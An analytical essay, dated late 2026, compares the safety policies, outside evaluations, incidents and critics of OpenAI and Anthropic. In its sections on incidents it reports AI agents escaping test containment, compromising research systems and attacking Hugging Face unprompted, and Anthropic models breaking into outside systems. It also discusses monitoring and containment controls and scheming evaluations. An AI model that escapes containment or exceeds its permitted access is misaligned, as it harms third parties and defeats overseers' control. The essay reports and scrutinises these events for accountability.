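Tests of a rival's models reveal very little about how the company works. OpenAI tested Claude through the same kind of API that paying customers use, so it saw the model's answers and some of its written reasoning. It couldn't learn who at Anthropic had access to the model's weights, how well the company guarded them, how much research it left to AI systems, or what happened when a safety test went badly just before a planned release. The abandoned 2026 agreement wouldn't have provided this information either, and it would have left out unreleased models,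 which matter most for the pace of the race.

Outside evaluators might see some of this. Both companies were expanding their work with them by the autumn, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. If the models of AI races are right, evaluators would be most useful if they published a lot about how careful each company is and as little as possible about how far ahead it is.

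## What the public record shows about safety at both companies

By 18 November 2026, a fair amount of information about safety at OpenAI and Anthropic was public. Both companies had published the rules they meant to follow, evaluators had studied unreleased models at both, and California had sued OpenAI on 16 November. Much of this information comes from the companies themselves, so the unfavorable parts deserve more trust than the favorable ones.

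### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began in September 2023 as a set of "if-then" promises. If a model gained certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would need certain safeguards before going further. Version 2.2 (2025) set thresholds for both help with weapons of mass destruction and AI that automates AI research. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These had to resist both misuse and the theft of the model's weights by attackers who don't work for a government.

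If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it had to find a temporary measure that worked equally well. If that failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. Anthropic also promised to pause training on any model at least as capable as that one until the company's security met the standard.

Anthropic's old promise to pause already had an exception, set out in a footnote. If another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

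On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced these rules with version 3.0, which separates the measures the company plans to take whatever happens from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps that division. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

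The two lists differ most at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that any developer who reaches it should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state couldn't steal the weights and cause a catastrophe with them. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central records of its important AI development work, use AI to search them for trouble, and assess its models' alignment systematically. It could take all of these useful steps and still fall short of its own recommendation.

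#### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.4 includes two commitments to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is controlling the risk well, it will delay as needed to match them.

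Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation and may be the most likely one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves it free not to pause.

Both commitments also depend on evidence about rivals. If Altman was right that Anthropic doesn't really know what OpenAI is doing, Anthropic may be unable to tell that it is ahead or that its rivals are careful, in which case neither promise would take effect. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply and will have to use its judgment.

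The threshold has been hard to define. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost would cross it. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly a large part of the reason, and further acceleration seemed likely.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, the combined gain is 9-fold. At double speed, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July, Anthropic added that the threshold doesn't count as crossed if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress run out. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach this threshold.

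#### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite by describing what had worked and what hadn't. The old policy had led the company to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were ambiguous. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

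Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier standards and claimed to meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

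Its main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

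Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, which goes further than the prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example of two developers, a lone pause hurt the company that paused but still made a disaster less likely. Anthropic's claim is true only if losing a careful company's research and influence adds more risk than the pause removes. That may be so, but Anthropic isn't the best judge of it because it has a lot to lose from pausing.

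Anthropic also admits that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" when it changed the policy. Changing a promise openly in advance is better than breaking it under pressure, but it also means the promise was never tested in the situation it was written for. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. He reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei has since defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

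### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's counterpart, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is stricter about stopping, at least as written. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each kind of danger has two levels. A model at the High level makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it must "halt further development".

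A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is a doubling of speed. An AI system that tripled the pace of research could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it was also superhuman at research. A model would reach OpenAI's threshold later, but reaching it would call for a stronger response.

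OpenAI's leaders also have wide discretion over what the framework requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. The halt may also be short. It lasts only until OpenAI has written suitable standards, though the safeguards must then be good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

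OpenAI, too, may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
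| When the company must delay | It has clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that all close rivals are careful | A model is Critical and OpenAI lacks safeguards for that level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
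| If a rival is careless | No commitment to delay | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| Routine publication | Risk reports every three to six months | Test results with major releases |

#### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its framework in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

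OpenAI was open about an inconvenient result and spent money responding to it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. But OpenAI published the Critical rating and the safeguards for release together, so the framework's wording may not have required a halt once the rating was official. OpenAI was also revising the framework by then, and changing the rules as the first model reaches their top level will make it easier for the company to comply with them.

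In late September OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full "safety cases" like those in aviation as an aspiration that the company was still working toward.

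Laws now require both companies to have a written safety policy. In May, OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with California and European rules, and it says its Preparedness Framework still includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a compliance document, which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized for having no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. The voluntary policies are the easiest to compare, and each company can change its own at any time.

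### What outsiders had checked

A developer usually publishes a "system card" with a new model, describing how the model did in safety tests. Anthropic's risk reports are broader, covering the company's overall risk at a given date, including risk from some models it uses only internally. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the danger. It may remove sensitive passages from the public version, but at least 200 employees get the full text. If Anthropic concludes that a model it has started using internally poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

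This improves on system cards because it covers some models that customers can't use yet. The reports still depend on Anthropic's judgment, which the company has found harder to rely on. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Partly for that reason, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

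Outside checks help, but Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms if they protect confidential information.

According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. That should reassure people more about the models the report covered than about the next ones. A weak method can still give the right answer while models are clearly too limited to cause a catastrophe, but it becomes dangerous when the answer is less obvious, and Anthropic has already said that its assessments are getting harder.

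OpenAI uses outside testers too. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment for the system card of GPT-5.6, released in July. Apollo looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

#### Evaluators who have seen inside both companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the best evidence that outsiders can learn something about safety inside these companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. So at least one outside organization had seen things at both OpenAI and Anthropic that neither Altman nor Amodei could see at the other's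 company.

METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one, and the companies approved which private information it could reveal. METR probably had to accept that condition to get access, but it means the public learned less than METR did. The assessment was also more than seven months old when Altman spoke, and both companies had built more capable models since.

OpenAI was trying to make such access more regular through the outside assessments it announced two days before the summit. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, to METR and Apollo Research. All four will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment inside the company. The protocols cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes, and when assessors may publish. Anthropic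 had also said it would let evaluators work inside the company.

Embedded assessors could answer many questions that they couldn't answer by testing a public model. But the program had barely begun when Altman spoke, so it showed that OpenAI was willing to be inspected, not that it had passed an inspection. The program's value will depend a lot on whether the assessors can publish findings OpenAI dislikes.

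### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected the evidence, and a panel of independent experts assigned the grades.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the index's six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The evidence included public material and information that the companies supplied. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the grades.

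| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. On the usual American scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B− is worth 2.7. The institute seems to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. The letters therefore convey little about the distance between them. The gap in points, 0.38, is more informative, but a few different judgments by the panel could change it noticeably.

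The overall score also combines very different things, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and how it plans to control superhuman AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers treated military work as a risk of current harm. Many people would consider that a separate question from whether a model is under control. None of the six categories is devoted to the security of model weights. eWeek warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

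The index came out in early July, before the public knew about that month's attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect its worst known failure. The index does take Anthropic's February rewrite into account, and Axios reports that the reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

A company can come first in such a ranking and still be unsafe. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with the ranking if he thinks the best company in the industry still isn't good enough.

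### OpenAI's agents and the California lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing models without enough safeguards or monitoring. He wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its agents and to impose financial penalties.

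The suit centers on the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out of their test environment. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

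Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). His press release gives the figure as "at least 80". OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to his office's figures in Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). If both counts are right and cover the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of them.

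The 80 incidents probably varied a lot in seriousness, and an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website is a much smaller problem than one that attacks a company. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigators. No court had ruled on these allegations as of 18 November. The incident count is stronger evidence than the rest if it came from OpenAI, as Bonta says.

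OpenAI's published account, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, agrees with much of this. OpenAI explains that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The company stresses that nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face, and it concludes that the whole industry needs stronger standards. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous.

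OpenAI points out that nobody ordered the attack. This is a defense against a charge of malice, but it makes the alignment failure look worse, because the agents picked the target themselves. OpenAI needs to understand why they picked it, and until then it needs containment that works.

In August, OpenAI committed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to more secure research environments, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research. It described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, the day of Altman's remark. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the new arrangements, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output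 within 35 seconds of an instruction.

Anthropic could read that day, in some detail, how OpenAI said it contained its models, but it couldn't tell whether the controls worked. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also assured the public before the July attack that it tested its models under strict control.

### Anthropic's incidents

In October, researchers from the security firm Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. The intrusion shows a gap in the company's ordinary security, but it is much weaker evidence about the security of the model weights, which a sensible company would keep in a separate, better-protected system.

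The intrusion also doesn't show that OpenAI would have done better, because nobody had published a comparable attack on OpenAI's business systems. OpenAI seems to have taken the lesson seriously, since it announced on 2 November that Cathedral would help test OpenAI's defenses.

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organizations' systems, in the four cases the company described to investors. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked that letter back, according to Calvin's list of complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

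Both companies say their models were being tested for hacking ability and the test environment failed to contain them. OpenAI had more known incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face looks worse than anything Anthropic has disclosed. But OpenAI's 80 incidents and Anthropic's four are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted models that had gained unauthorized access to real systems, while California counted occasions when OpenAI lost control of agents, which is a wider category.

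California's figure came from an official inquiry and was about three times the number OpenAI had disclosed. No state has published a similar count for Anthropic. The company may have told investors about every serious case, and it had strong legal reasons to do so, but OpenAI's lower number is a reason not to treat voluntary disclosure as a full count.

### Which kinds of safety an outsider could judge

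The record is most useful on misuse. Outsiders can test public models by attacking them, and in 2025 the companies tested each other's models and found strengths and weaknesses in both companies' models. Anthropic has unusually strict filters for biology, and Amodei says the company has caught and blocked possible attempts to use Claude for bioweapons. OpenAI withheld its most powerful hacking tools from the general public in May, as Anthropic had in April. An outsider could reasonably conclude that both companies take misuse seriously, but would struggle to say which protects people better overall.

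The public record also includes a lot of evidence on alignment, most of it discouraging. Models from both companies have attacked systems they had no permission to access. OpenAI has the worse known record, and its monitoring failed badly in July. That is a good reason to trust its containment less than Anthropic's, at least until outsiders have checked the new controls. It is weaker evidence about which company's models are better aligned, because the tests, safeguards and amount of disclosure differed between the companies.

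Outsiders could learn how both companies aimed to secure their model weights, but very little about whether they succeeded. Anthropic says openly that its ASL-3 standard isn't meant to stop insiders who already have access to systems that handle the weights, or employees working for a foreign state, so it had not promised protection against the most capable thieves. OpenAI requires stronger security as its models become more dangerous, but that requirement isn't evidence that its security would stop a break-in.

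Pace is the hardest of the four to judge. The policies show when each company might slow down, and Anthropic's warning to investors suggested that its threshold was close. METR had seen private information about progress at both companies in the spring, but nobody outside the companies could compare how fast each was building new models in November with how well it understood those models. Anthropic had no firm rule requiring it to stop in a close race. OpenAI had one for Critical models, but its leaders could satisfy it by deciding that their safeguards were good enough.

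The evidence slightly favors Anthropic as the company that behaved more carefully in public. It reports on its risks more regularly, it came first in the July index, and its known incidents were less serious. OpenAI has a firmer rule about halting development and new embedded assessors, but neither had yet produced much evidence. None of this supports a confident ranking of the two companies on the security of model weights or the pace of development, where a mistake could be hardest to reverse. Altman's "I don't know" was a fair answer on security and pace, but he could have said more about misuse and Anthropic's published rules.

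## Critics who said Anthropic is not safe, and commentators on both companies

Other people were much more willing than Altman to say whether Anthropic is safe. On 18 November, the day he spoke, a group of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The signatories of the three-sentence statement accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI while it warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that favor it. They want people to reject what they call its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

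The organizer was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had also organized the 2023 statement on extinction that both Altman and Amodei signed. The center wrote in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had joined a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort.

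### Who signed

The statement's website displays the names of about 90 signatories, who have very different views on AI. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks nobody should build superintelligence with today's methods, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the law professor Laurence Tribe, Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, the novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal.

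*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw the danger of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Hendrycks also claimed that other AI safety groups agreed in private. Outsiders can't check this, and a group that agrees only in private may have reservations about the wording.

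The wording is broad enough that these signatories, who usually disagree, may have signed for different reasons, which would make their agreement less impressive. Soares would presumably object to any company that tried to build superintelligence. Verdon is more likely to object to one company having so much influence over who else may build it.

The signatories also probably differ in how much they know about Anthropic. Several are AI safety researchers, including Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. But about a dozen are mathematicians, and even mathematicians with a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in their field, have no special insight into how Anthropic tests its models.

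*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed the statement by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone can sign by filling in a form and confirming an email address, so the total is better evidence of how far the statement spread than of what experts think.

### Racing to build what it warns about

The facts behind this charge come largely from Anthropic's S-1. According to Constantin, the Center for AI Safety says the company warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. Whether that is reckless is a judgment that depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped.

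Anthropic's usual answer appears in the document it calls Claude's constitution, which *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes. The company describes its position as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with only developers who care less about safety. Amodei adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build and govern AI.

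The bet can fail in two ways. Powerful AI might arrive later, or not at all, if companies like Anthropic weren't spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. And even if it is coming anyway, Anthropic's care might reduce the danger by less than its joining the race increases it. In the model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams generally makes a disaster more likely.

In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this shocking. His title is unfair, because Hubinger was making a forecast, not a threat. But anyone who believes that forecast needs an excellent reason to help build the technology. Anthropic's bet is such a reason only if the risk would be higher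 without the company, say 12% instead of 10%. Nobody knows how to measure that difference, and the people at Anthropic who estimate it have careers and stock that depend on the answer.

### Using safety as branding

When a departing researcher criticized Anthropic in September, a spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

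That comparison is defensible, since Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's July index and its filters against biological weapons are unusually strict. But a company can have some of the strongest safeguards in its industry and still be unsafe. The charge of misleading branding is therefore strongest where people, such as customers or job applicants, take "safer than its rivals" to mean "safe".

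Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from the AI people use today, and that it used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and cybersecurity researchers reported that someone used it to steal Mexican government data. Like the statement's signatories, Khlaaf is suspicious of Anthropic's safety brand, but many of them are suspicious mainly because they worry about the catastrophes she thinks get too much attention.

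Holly Elmore, who signed the statement and runs the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to Anthropic's brand even if its safeguards are good. She calls it perhaps "the most insidious AI company" in *Anthropic delenda est* because it has popularized the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. By her reasoning, better safeguards could do harm by making that idea more convincing. Anthropic can't answer her with test results, because it would have to show that someone can build superintelligence safely, which nobody has yet done.

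### Weakening its pledges

Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy did drop the company's unilateral commitments to pause. The word "quietly" in the statement is harder to justify, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation of its reasons.

Anthropic also wasn't alone in weakening its promises. Axios took the July index to mean that AI companies' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable. This makes it odd to single out Anthropic, though the critics could reply that a company that asks for trust because of its promises deserves more criticism when it weakens them.

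In its September defense, Anthropic still cited the policy as evidence of its care. City AM described the policy as setting out when to slow development, but by then the policy didn't commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival. Someone who read only City AM's report could easily have thought the old promise still applied.

### Lobbying for its own benefit

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would have overridden (preempted) significant parts of state AI law. Critics also thought it set a very high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. If they read it correctly, states could have lost some power to stop a release while the federal government gained a power it could rarely use.

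In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it read as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. He also feared that a weak law would use up a rare moment when Congress was willing to act. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. But because it would have displaced so much state law, he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

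Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody opens with their ideal bill. But he objects that lawmakers see a draft as what a company is asking for, so they will conclude from a weak one that the company would be satisfied with little.

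Anthropic soon promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, Amodei conceded that the preemption clause was too broad and that the company shouldn't have made the text look like a finished bill. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation and said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports.

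The company's record in California is also mixed. Lansing points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, which was far weaker. But Anthropic opposed an early version of SB 1047, and after legislators amended it, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He also says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

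Anthropic did circulate a bill with a preemption clause that its own chief executive now considers too broad. Calling this "self-serving" is a claim about motive, and a company could also accept broad preemption because it thinks a weak national law is the most it can get.

Some people accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that are too strict. In August the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right about a law that required expensive tests but made it hard to block a release, since a rich company could pay for the tests and then release what it liked. But Anthropic says its proposals would cover only frontier models, which few small companies can afford to build.

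### Nathan Calvin's exchange with Amodei

The leaked bill also led to the most detailed public argument about Anthropic's record. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's answer to the backlash was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X two days later in a long post that had more than 800,000 views within hours.

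Calvin had listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and summarizes Amodei's replies, which fall into three groups:

| What Calvin criticized | How Amodei replied |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; massive spending on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and predates his call to slow down |
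| The end of unilateral commitments to slow or stop; a legal compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed break-ins by Claude on a badly configured test; the comment "you can't do safety from second place"; the draft bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei took responsibility for the last group, though Mowshowitz thinks he regards some rate of error as acceptable. Amodei mostly conceded poor communication and poor political judgment, but he conceded nothing about the race, which worries the MisAnthropic signatories most. "Ordinary business" is also a weak defense against them, because a leading AI company's ordinary business is to build more capable AI as fast as it can.

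#### The choices Amodei called costly

Amodei answered with nine decisions from the same year that he said had made AI safer at a real cost to Anthropic:

- support for SB 53 and other state laws when regulation was unpopular
- very strict biological safeguards, which rivals use as a selling point against Claude
- the delay in releasing Mythos
- a policy essay on rapid AI progress
- the fight with the Pentagon
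- support for limits on chip exports
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control
- long public reports on its models and their risks
- a contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Sacrifices are better evidence than promises, because a company that didn't care about safety would be less likely to make sacrifices for it. The delayed release of Mythos is probably the best example. Anthropic first had models of that class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

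The dates support him. OpenAI had a security model at roughly the same level by 7 May, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival in hacking ability had more or less disappeared before most customers could buy Mythos. But the delay also brought Anthropic publicity, and it didn't stop the company from using Mythos for its own research.

The list is less persuasive as a whole. Limits on chip exports hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so that policy may help Anthropic at least as much as it hurts. The stock contribution was generous but has little to do with whether Claude is under control. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine choices required substantial sacrifices and doesn't think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, some in ways the public can't easily see.

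#### Whether rivals follow

Amodei defended the whole record with his "race to the top" argument, which goes further than the calculated bet because it requires competitors to change what they do. The bet could succeed if Anthropic were simply more careful than whoever would have taken its place.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which is some evidence that Anthropic's safeguards influence its rivals. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused the change, because all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Better evidence would be a safeguard that rivals adopted soon after Anthropic did, when no government was asking for it.

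The February rewrite is some evidence against the theory, because it suggests Anthropic didn't expect its rivals to follow it on the most expensive safety measure. If companies do copy Anthropic, they can also copy it when it weakens its safety commitments.

Another weakness of the theory is that it can justify almost anything. If Anthropic has to be at the frontier to do good, then a chip team, a giant computing deal and a record share offering can all be defended as safety measures. Amodei would need to say what would convince him that the strategy had failed. One such sign could be a year in which Anthropic kept its lead but safety practices across the industry got worse. Judging by the July index, this may already have begun.

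Mowshowitz doesn't fully side with either man. He writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks great if AI safety is a hard problem that competent, conscientious people can solve with roughly its current methods. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone, including Anthropic. Calvin and Amodei could agree on every item in both lists and still disagree about how hard the problem is.

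### Doubts about both companies

Anthropic had enjoyed a better reputation than OpenAI among people worried about AI. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had largely avoided the public resignations and rebukes OpenAI had suffered. That changed when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic. By the following month, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive, and its critics now included people who had long hoped it would succeed.

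Coxon concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly", but he faulted them for different reasons. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, Anthropic's better understanding of the danger hasn't slowed it down, and may have given its staff a reason to hurry.

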